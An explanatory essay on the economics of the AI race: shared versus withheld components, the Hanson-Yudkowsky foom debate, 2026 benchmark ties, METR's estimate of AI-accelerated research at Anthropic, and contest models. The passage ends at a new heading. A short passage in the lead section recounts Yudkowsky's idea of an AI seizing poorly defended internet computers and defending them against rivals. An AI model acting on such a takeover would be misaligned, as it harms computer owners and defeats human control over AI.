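# Why AI developers race to build a single winning system instead of contributing shared components

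## Building the whole system or supplying a part

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from a small group of companies, each trying to build a more capable model than its rivals. A developer with the same skills could instead work out a better training method, assemble a dataset or write a safety test, and share the result with every other developer. Companies and researchers do both kinds of work, often within the same organization, but the most money goes to those trying to build the whole system. This is partly because of what such a system consists of and which of its parts a developer can keep to itself.

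### What a frontier laboratory makes

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most are companies that earn their money by selling access to their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, a small unit of the information a model processes. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, published when the company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Computing power is the company's biggest expense. It has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

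The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers turn that computing power into a product. They first collect billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, many from the internet, then clean and sort them with the help of hired workers. In pre-training, they run these examples through a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number, called a weight, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The final weights hold everything the model has learned, so for practical purposes they are the model.

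In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on examples from a particular field, or reward its good answers and penalise its bad ones. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding", which is code that lets a model plan and use tools. The finished product is a system, as distinct from a model such as GPT-5. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models.

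Developers also test their models for ability and danger throughout development, and apply safety methods where the results are worrying. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

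### Which ingredients a developer can share or withhold

Economists sort goods by two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates with rice, music and land. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot, whereas both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, as a landowner can with a fence backed by law.

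Computing power is rivalrous and excludable. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, a chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can deny others access. The makers of data and algorithms can also keep them private, but they have little control over who uses them after publication.

| Ingredient | What the maker loses when others use it too | How the maker can withhold it |
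|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The use of the chips while others occupy them | Refuse access to the chips |
| Training data | Nothing; its own copy stays as it was | Keep the dataset private |
| Training methods | Nothing; it can go on using the method | Leave the method unpublished |
| Weights | Nothing; its own copy stays as it was | Keep the file and sell only the model's answers |
| Software around the model | Nothing; its own copy stays as it was | Keep the code private |
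| Tests | Some of their worth, if developers train models on the questions | Keep the questions private |
| Safety methods | Nothing; it can go on using the method | Leave the method unpublished |

"Nothing" in this table means no loss of use. A laboratory that publishes a training method can still train with it, but it is no longer the only one that can, and that advantage may have been worth more than the method itself. Most of the disagreement over sharing is about losing this advantage.

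Goods that cost nothing to share but that the owner can withhold are called club goods. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* calls them excludable public goods. Unpublished methods and private weights fit this description, but keeping them secret doesn't fully protect the abilities they give a model. A competitor can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation, even when the teacher's weights are secret. A company that sells answers therefore gives away a little of the ability that produced them. Releasing weights is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

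Releasing a model's weights also shares less than it appears to. *Open weights* are trained weights that a developer has released for others to run and modify. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) counts DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the models whose makers released weights but withheld training data. OLMo, a model from the research institute Ai2, comes with its data, training code and documentation, so an outsider can rebuild it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to make the next model as well as use the current one. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer that releases weights but keeps the data and computing power "has redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce" it.

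Some releases help competitors more directly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes two effects of openness. Downloadable weights make it cheaper for customers to adapt that model. Public design information, reference code and test resources also make it cheaper for them to adapt competing models, so an established company that publishes these makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market. The second effect is assumed in the paper's economic model, not measured, but it describes fairly well what a cautious executive would worry about.

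### Decisive systems and shared components

A *shared component* is a part of AI development that one developer makes and others can use, such as a published method, a dataset, a software tool, a protocol, a safety test or open weights. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is probably the most successful example. It uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. Most of the leading general-purpose models now use the transformer, including those of Google's competitors.

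A *decisive system* is an AI system that would give its builder a lasting lead over all rivals, in the market or in power. Nobody has built one. The usual candidate is a system that does AI research well enough to design its own successor, which then designs a better one, and so on. The idea is that this process, called recursive self-improvement, would let the system's owner pull away from competitors who still relied on human researchers. Anthropic lists recursive self-improvement among the risks in its stock-market filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's concern that models could pass flaws on to the models they help to build, and that new versions could arrive too quickly for anyone to check them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the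 core of the business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. People disagree about whether even a self-improving system would secure a lasting lead.

### Some terms from economics

In a *winner-take-all* scheme, the first or best competitor gets nearly everything and the rest get nearly nothing, even when the margin is narrow. By contrast, an apple picker paid a fixed rate per box earns half as much for picking half as many apples. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI development increasingly resembles the winner-take-all case. The company that first reaches an important capability can win market share, attract the best staff and data, and set the standards that others must follow.

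A *contest* is a competition in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize and does not get them back if it loses. Anthropic's computing contracts are an example of such spending, because the company owes much of the money even if its models fail to sell. A contest can have second and third prizes instead of being winner-take-all, and their size affects how hard the competitors push.

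An *externality* is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. It can be harmful, as with pollution, or beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. AI development produces both kinds. A published method benefits companies that never helped fund it, and a dangerous product rushed to release can hurt people who never bought it.

A *public good* is neither rivalrous nor excludable. National defence is the textbook case, and a published scientific idea is another unless a patent protects it. Markets tend to produce too few public goods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with an example. Bob and Sally each value a local radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50, while Bob gains 100 by *free riding*, which means benefiting from other people's contributions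 without contributing. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally. So neither pays and they get no station, although both would have preferred to split the cost. Economists call this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone.

If the station had cost 80, either of them would have gained by building it alone. Similarly, a company may write a software tool because it needs one, and then give up little by releasing it. Safety work is often more like the station that costs 150. Grey and Segerie observe that each company benefits when its competitors improve their security, but would rather let them pay for it.

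The radio station comparison understates the problem because it leaves out rivalry. Bob does not mind if Sally listens, but a laboratory may mind very much if a competitor uses its method to train a better model, because the competitor might then win the contest. When a part helps others win, its maker has a reason to withhold it even if it cost nothing to produce, which ordinary free riding does not explain.

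### Three different prizes

Talk of "winning" the AI race conflates several goals a developer might have. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted in October 2026 that none of the four companies in its title had defined "winning" in a filing, and that leading a public benchmark is not the same as earning revenue.

One prize is a commercial lead, meaning more customers, more revenue or better margins than anyone else. Several companies can do well at once, and technical merit only partly determines which one leads. In late November 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score of 174, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. A company must also keep renewing its lead, since no company's paid model has stayed on top for long. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet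 Daily News) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

Scientific credit goes to whoever publishes a result first, so a researcher earns it by sharing the result. That credit doesn't necessarily bring a commercial lead. *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* recounts that Google's researchers had the credit for the transformer, OpenAI built ChatGPT on that design, and Google then developed its Gemini assistant in response to the competitive threat from OpenAI.

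The remaining prize is strategic power over everyone else, the ability to get one's way against rivals and perhaps against governments. No laboratory has it. Unlike a commercial lead, a company could, in principle, hold this power through a model it had never sold. It is also much harder to divide than a market, which two companies can split profitably, because only one company can have power over everyone else.

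These differences affect what a developer is likely to share. A developer that wants credit has to publish, while one that wants revenue will publish some things and hide others, depending on what sells. A developer that believes it or a competitor could gain strategic power has the strongest reason to withhold anything that might help a competitor get there first, and may well do so even if it cares little about money.

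### The main developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. All three released new flagship models in November 2026, as did the Chinese company Alibaba. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists them all as closed, meaning they are available only through their makers' or partners' services. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February. Meta sells low-priced models for routine tasks, and Thinking Machines Lab, a younger American company, also competes on price. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot release open weights, and Baidu released a new open-weight model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Amazon also has an open-weight model, and Microsoft is investing in its own models. The chipmaker Nvidia supplies many of these companies. *AI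 in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, for $12.93 billion.

### The choice in plain form

Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 75 times what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. This comparison overstates the returns to building a whole system, because it sets one of the most successful frontier laboratories against an operating business and leaves out every company that tried to build a leading model and failed. It also doesn't show that supplying parts is always unprofitable. Nvidia has a very large business supplying chips, and it can charge for each one because chips are rivalrous and excludable. It is harder to make money from a part that becomes available to everyone as soon as anyone has it.

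A developer who contributes such a part gets no monopoly on it, but can be fairly sure of using its own work, using whatever others contribute in return, and gaining some reputation. A developer who tries to build the winning system will probably fail and lose what it spent, but might end up with nearly everything. On average, a one-in-ten chance of 100 is worth 10, which is better than a certain 5 and worse than a certain 15. Real developers do not know the odds or the size of the prize, and their own decisions to share or withhold work change both. When does a developer gain more from a small chance of owning the whole system than from a sure share in a common one?

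## Would the first system take the whole prize?

Trying to build a whole system is most worth the risk if the first developer to succeed keeps nearly all of the gains. If rivals can match the system within months, the winner gets only a brief increase in sales, and the surer return from contributing shared components looks better. Before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, two writers debated which outcome to expect, and much of today's disagreement still follows their arguments.

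### A company that keeps its tools to itself

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help improve other tools, so the improvements can run in a loop. Such loops usually stop after a while. Hanson counted at most three in human history that lasted long enough to change how fast the world economy grows. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that will keep improving one another. It plans to spend millions on the loop, sell a few minor patents along the way, and keep the main improvements for its own team. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter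 and dominate most industries.

The prize is so large that an investor might back UberTool even if its chance of success were very small. Hanson asked what evidence should persuade the investor that even this small chance was real. The closest historical case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought a few more key insights would not have saved the team, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

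Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes an engineer a little faster but leaves the engineer's brain the same, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the system that does the designing.

### What makes the winner's margin large

In his post "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed fifteen factors that would determine how far the best product beat the others. The title refers to the worry behind the debate, that if one AI is going to dominate, everyone else needs it to have friendly goals. These are eight of the factors.

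| Factor | What it means | Effect on the winner's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones | Larger |
| Cumulative advantage | Winning once makes it easier to win again | Larger |
| Unequal resources | Some competitors have much more to spend than others | Larger |
| Grabbing it first | Seizing and holding a resource costs much less than the resource is worth | Larger |
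| Information leaks | Competitors find out about the best design and copy it | Smaller |
| Shared standards | Common designs make leaked information easier to understand and use | Smaller |
| Interdependence | Firms buy from one another, so suppliers gain when a customer wins | Smaller |
| Niches | Competitors can survive by serving different needs | Smaller |

Lumpy design makes the first system more likely to take the whole prize, because a single brilliant idea is easy to keep secret and hard to do without, whereas a rival who lacks one of a thousand small improvements still has the other 999. Leaks help rivals more when firms share standards, because news of a competitor's method is most useful to a firm whose own product works in much the same way.

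The ancestor of all present life seems to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists eliminated far fewer of their competitors. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky agreed with the factors and added some of his own. He suggested, for example, that competitors share more when they have similar values and expect smooth payoffs, and less when they think about "being the first to reach the Holy Grail". He used this to explain why Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

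Together, the two lists imply that believing the race is winner-take-all can help make it so. Developers who expect a Holy Grail keep their methods secret, so less information leaks and, by Hanson's reasoning, the margin between the best and the rest grows. A developer who expected small margins, and therefore published, would help keep them small. Competitors thus partly determine the size of the prize, but secrecy is only one factor among many, so this doesn't mean that belief alone could produce a decisive system.

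### Can one AI use what another has learned?

Yudkowsky gave a technical reason to expect one project to pull ahead alone. If two AIs of different design both learn what an apple is, each stores the idea in its own internal form, which the other can't readily use. In 2008, AI builders could get databases of examples, but they could not buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new program. It was easier to have the new program learn everything again, so he doubted that an economy of AIs would improve together by trading knowledge and skills.

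In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was describing a young technology. New technologies tend to come in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, before most makers settle on one. They then compete over small variations, and anyone who uses an unusual standard tends to lose ground. Academic AI had not settled on a common approach, which Hanson blamed partly on researchers wanting papers more than working systems. Commercial software makers already tried much harder to be compatible. He expected loners who started from scratch to lose to groups whose members could build on one another's improvements.

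This stemmed from a disagreement about what an AI mostly consists of. Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, its many small modular pieces. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers use similar architectures, the industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A project would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights to pull far ahead of the rest. He calculated that twenty insights, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million (2 to the 20th power), and thought even this would be nowhere near enough. He saw little sign of such a series in AI research.

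Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was defending the easier claim, since AIs might keep pace with one another and still leave all humans far behind. That outcome would matter a great deal for safety, but it would not support the winner-take-all argument, because no single developer would take the whole prize.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, took a position closer to Hanson's in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating, designing a circuit or testing code. The collection is general because some services develop new ones. AI research also consists of such tasks, so people can automate it bit by bit. Recursive improvement then happens across the whole research and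 development process, without requiring any single agent to rewrite itself.

In this picture, there may be no decisive system to build. A developer that makes the best service for one task still depends on other developers for the rest, and a rival can replace that service without replacing everything else. Supplying components becomes the normal way to participate in AI development.

Today's products resemble this on the surface. PYMNTS describes a cheap Meta model, Muse Ember, that does repetitive work while a larger model plans, and an OpenAI cybersecurity model that only approved customers can use. But many of the specialised products are versions of one general model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which it sells to verified security and biology customers, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, according to TecAdmin. The company behind such products has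 one very expensive asset that improves all of them at once. Drexler's argument also leaves open who owns the automated research process. If one company owns a large part of it, that company could pull ahead without building the self-rewriting agent that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### How the predictions have aged

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Rival developers now use the transformer architecture and train their models in broadly the same stages. A researcher who changes companies can immediately apply most of what they know, and a published improvement is likely to work on a competitor's model too.

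Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about trading learned content. A developer cannot extract GPT-6.2's knowledge of chemistry and insert it into Gemini, even though both companies use similar methods, because that knowledge is spread across weights that only work together. So each frontier laboratory pays to train its models to learn what its rivals' models have already learned. Developers can avoid this by continuing to train a model from open weights or by training a model on a stronger model's answers, but they still usually train leading models from raw data.

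Both men misjudged how that training would work. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He had some hope for Cyc, a long-running project where people typed common-sense facts into a database by hand. Developers have since got a long way by feeding raw text to transformers. Hanson can still claim to have been partly right, because he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and a model trained on the internet does.

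Yudkowsky said at the time that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He also made fun of a plan to raise venture capital, buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. The frontier laboratories went on to do roughly that. Their success counts against his expectation that progress would depend on a few people understanding intelligence deeply. Progress depended much more on computing power and many engineering improvements, which in Hanson's terms makes the design less lumpy, though it also gives an advantage to whoever has the most money.

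Yudkowsky's central prediction, that one project would go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks, has not come true. It has not failed either, because it applied to an AI that could do the work of improving itself, and developers are only now approaching that point.

### Leaders separated by weeks

If the leading developer were pulling away, its models should be getting harder to match. The research group Epoch AI tracks this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, up from the 157 a Google model had scored in early September. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and was alone in front for eight days, until OpenAI released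 GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed the two models, which roughly tied, as the top two on the index.

Training takes much longer than those eight days, so OpenAI must have already had a comparable model nearly ready. The two companies, working separately, got to about the same level at about the same time. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* describes an earlier near-tie, on a different index, between models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released in late 2025.

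Which company leads also depends on the measurement. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record score in mathematics but puts Claude Fable 5.1 three points ahead of it in software engineering. Lee's overall scores for the two models are two or three points below those Epoch published in October, so the uncertainty is about as large as the gaps between the leaders. On the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 comes first at its longest thinking setting, but Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* points out that it ties with its main rivals at the next setting down. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models in eleven fields, from chip design to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

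These differences fit Hanson's idea of niches, since two companies can each be the best at something. But the niches are not equally important. A lead in law brings in law firms as customers, while a lead in software engineering or AI research may help a company build its next model. Those fields therefore matter more than the overall score to anyone worried about a compounding lead.

The companies that release open weights are further behind, by months. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about as capable as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The practical gap may be larger. When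 Epoch gave models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, the kind that closed models handled best.

A six-month lead is short compared with the one a patent gives, and it suggests that most of what a frontier laboratory discovers soon becomes available to others in some form. How much the lead matters depends on what a developer can do in six months.

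### A lead in capability and a lead in revenue

The companies with equal scores have unequal sales. At the rates Anthropic and OpenAI had reached in late November, Anthropic earned about 54 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI opened this market with ChatGPT in November 2022 and was the much larger business for years. Being first gave it an enormous number of users but did not stop a later company from overtaking it in revenue.

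Prices are another sign that customers have a choice. A company whose customers had nowhere else to go would have little reason to cut prices or to argue about a rival's cost per task. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for the text that customers send to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million for its answers, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin. Eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, a cut of 20 per cent from the previous Astra, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. OpenAI also advertised that Astra had beaten Fable on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost per task, though the comparison was not quite like for like, because it had Fable running at its most expensive setting and Astra at a lower one.

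Changing suppliers takes some work, because customers write software around a particular model's behaviour. But even an upgrade from the same company can break that software. Fable 5.2 rejects some instructions that older Claude models accepted, so customers moving to it may have to change their code. When upgrading also takes work, switching to a rival's model is relatively less trouble.

The suppliers also depend on one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services while developing their own models. When a customer picks Claude over Gemini and buys it through Google's cloud, Google loses a sale of its own model but presumably earns something from the sale of Claude. This is the interdependence Hanson describes, and it spreads the winner's gains to other companies.

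A small lead can still be worth a lot of money while it lasts, since models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. If other companies' customers behave the same way, a developer six months behind can compete for only a small part of the spending. The share of revenue from new models overstates how much customers care about having the best model, because new models are sometimes cheaper as well as better, and because it includes customers who upgraded from one Claude model to another. But it helps explain why a company can spend heavily to get a few months ahead without expecting to stay ahead for years. The present market seems to reward staying near the front, and it has room there for at least two companies, probably three.

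### Research that speeds itself up

Sales figures cannot rule out a future in which AI does most AI research and the owner of the best research model leaves everyone else behind. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

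METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that on well-specified tasks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

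METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses, with much less confidence, that about 80 per cent of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The AI mostly assists human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the test scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure could mean that the older scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which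 may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

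Readers also cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could increase the danger by showing others how to go faster. Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals do not yet know everything it knows about speeding up research. That is some evidence of a lead, and it also shows how much the lead depends on keeping that information secret.

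Anthropic looks a little like UberTool in this respect, because its staff work with models that customers can't buy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, known in METR's assessment as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. The ties on public indexes are therefore between models that companies have chosen to sell, and outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the companies' best internal models is larger or smaller.

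But Anthropic cannot stay hidden until it is ready to dominate most industries, as UberTool planned to, because it needs revenue from customers to pay for its computing contracts. To get those customers, it has to sell models close to its best, and rivals can study those models and learn from their answers.

### What a few months' lead is worth

METR studied only Anthropic, but a lead depends on how fast a company moves relative to its rivals. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up at the same rate, Anthropic may be moving twice as fast as before without gaining on them. OpenAI is also trying to speed up, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

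Suppose two developers improve according to the same rule, in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. The follower then reaches each level a fixed number of months after the leader, so the head start never gets longer. But as the pace rises, the same head start represents more progress. If the pace doubles, a six-month lag contains what used to be a year of progress.

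An equation Yudkowsky used in the debate shows how far this could go. It models a civilisation whose researchers run on the computers they design. In an ordinary world, he supposed, computing power *y* grows exponentially with time, *y* = e^*t*. If the researchers speed up along with their computers, progress depends on *y* instead of on the date, so d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant, and it approaches infinity as *t* approaches *C*. If two developers follow this equation, with *C* = 1 for the leader and *C* = 1.1 for the follower, the leader stays 0.1 units of time ahead.

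| Time | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 2.21 | 2.40 |

The follower is never more than 0.1 behind in time, but by the last row the leader's level is more than double the follower's. Nothing physical grows to infinity, and Yudkowsky meant the equation to hold only for a limited period.

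Hanson did not trust this kind of mathematics. He argued that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, yet growth is usually steady and exponential because returns diminish and other parts of the process hold it back. A model that includes only two factors that reinforce each other will predict explosive growth in almost anything. If he is right, a leader with a head start of a few months will stay ahead by the same percentage.

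METR looked for obstacles of this kind at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. This weakly favours Yudkowsky's side. METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the eleven weeks and said it was not confident in the result.

Developers do not all follow the same rule, either. Leaks shorten the follower's lag, because it is quicker to repeat a discovery than to make it. Unequal computing power can lengthen it. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more of both. A rival that learned all the leader's methods would still not have the leader's chips. If a follower makes progress at 80 per cent of the leader's speed, it needs 15 months to cover what the leader covers in 12, so it falls another three months behind with each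 year of the leader's progress. This is consistent with METR's finding that computing power did not cause the recent speed-up, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with a competitor that had less computing power.

Even a developer with a large lead in capability would have to turn it into a lasting advantage. In his comments on "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. This would combine cumulative advantage with seizing the computers first, and a company that expected it would treat a rival's three-month lead as an emergency. Hanson expected property rights and other institutions to hold, because powerful AIs would need them to keep the peace among themselves. The sales figures and test scores of 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what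 would happen at a level of capability that no developer has shown in public. Developers can therefore look at the ties of November and conclude either that the prize will have to be divided, if they agree with Hanson, or that the race is still open, if they agree with Yudkowsky.

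## How the shape of the reward decides whether sharing pays

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement is unresolved, but a laboratory that has just found a better training method still has to decide whether to publish it. It has to guess how large the prize is, how many rivals it has and how much a small advantage would improve its chances of winning. Economists study such decisions with simple mathematical models of contests. None of these models describes AI development exactly, but they show what makes sharing a disadvantage.

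### The basic contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock analysed a game in which people spend money to win a political favour. Nobody gets the money back, and the biggest spender does not always win. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals their share of all the money spent, as if each dollar bought one lottery ticket.

Suppose *n* equal developers compete for a prize worth *V*. If one spends *x* out of a total of *X*, it wins with probability *x*/*X*, and its expected profit is *Vx*/*X* − *x*. It should keep spending until one more unit adds one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Because the developers are equal, *X* = *nx*, so *x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, and each has an expected profit of *V*/*n*².

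With a prize of 100 and four developers, each spends 18.75 and expects a profit of 6.25. Together they spend 75 of the 100. If they each spent 1 instead, each would still have a 25 per cent chance of winning and would expect a profit of 24. But if one developer then raised its spending to 5, its chance would rise to 62.5 per cent and its expected profit to 57.5, so the low spending would not last without a binding agreement.

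### Who enters the race

A developer can also stay out of the contest and supply components. If that earns a sure amount *k*, developers will keep entering the contest until the expected profit from entering, *V*/*n*², falls to *k*. With a prize of 1,000 and a sure 10 from components, ten developers enter. Each spends 90 for a one-in-ten chance of 1,000, so its expected profit is 10. Together they spend 900 and keep 100, which is what the ten would have earned from components, so the prize leaves them no better off as a group.

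If the prize rises to 4,000, twenty developers enter and spend 3,800 in total. The ten newcomers would otherwise have supplied components, so a larger prize draws suppliers into the race even though it doesn't raise anyone's expected profit. Better pay for components has the opposite effect. With the prize back at 1,000 and components earning 40, only five enter. Developers act on the prize they expect, so if they expect 4,000 and the true figure is 1,000, twenty of them will still spend 3,800 competing for it.

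Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, tested this version of the model on 102 students at the University of Nottingham, who played fifty rounds in groups of six. In each round they could take 10 points for certain or compete for a prize, which was 50 points in some groups and 200 in others. The theory predicts two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. In the second half of the experiment, the averages were 2.5 and 3.7. The larger prize attracted more people, but earnings did not even out as predicted. In those rounds, counting the 100 points that every student received at the start of each round, students who competed for the small prize earned about 5 per cent less than those who stayed out, and students who competed for the large one earned about 10 per cent more.

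People may enter a losing contest because they enjoy winning. Morgan and colleagues mention an experiment by Roman Sheremeta in which people made costly efforts to win a prize worth nothing. But *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* reports an experiment in which fewer people entered when the guaranteed payment for staying out was higher.

The same crowding occurs when researchers choose among many problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, conclude that researchers in a competitive market put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and work on them too soon. Newcomers to a problem consider their own chance of success but not how much they lower everyone else's.

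### Whether to keep an improvement

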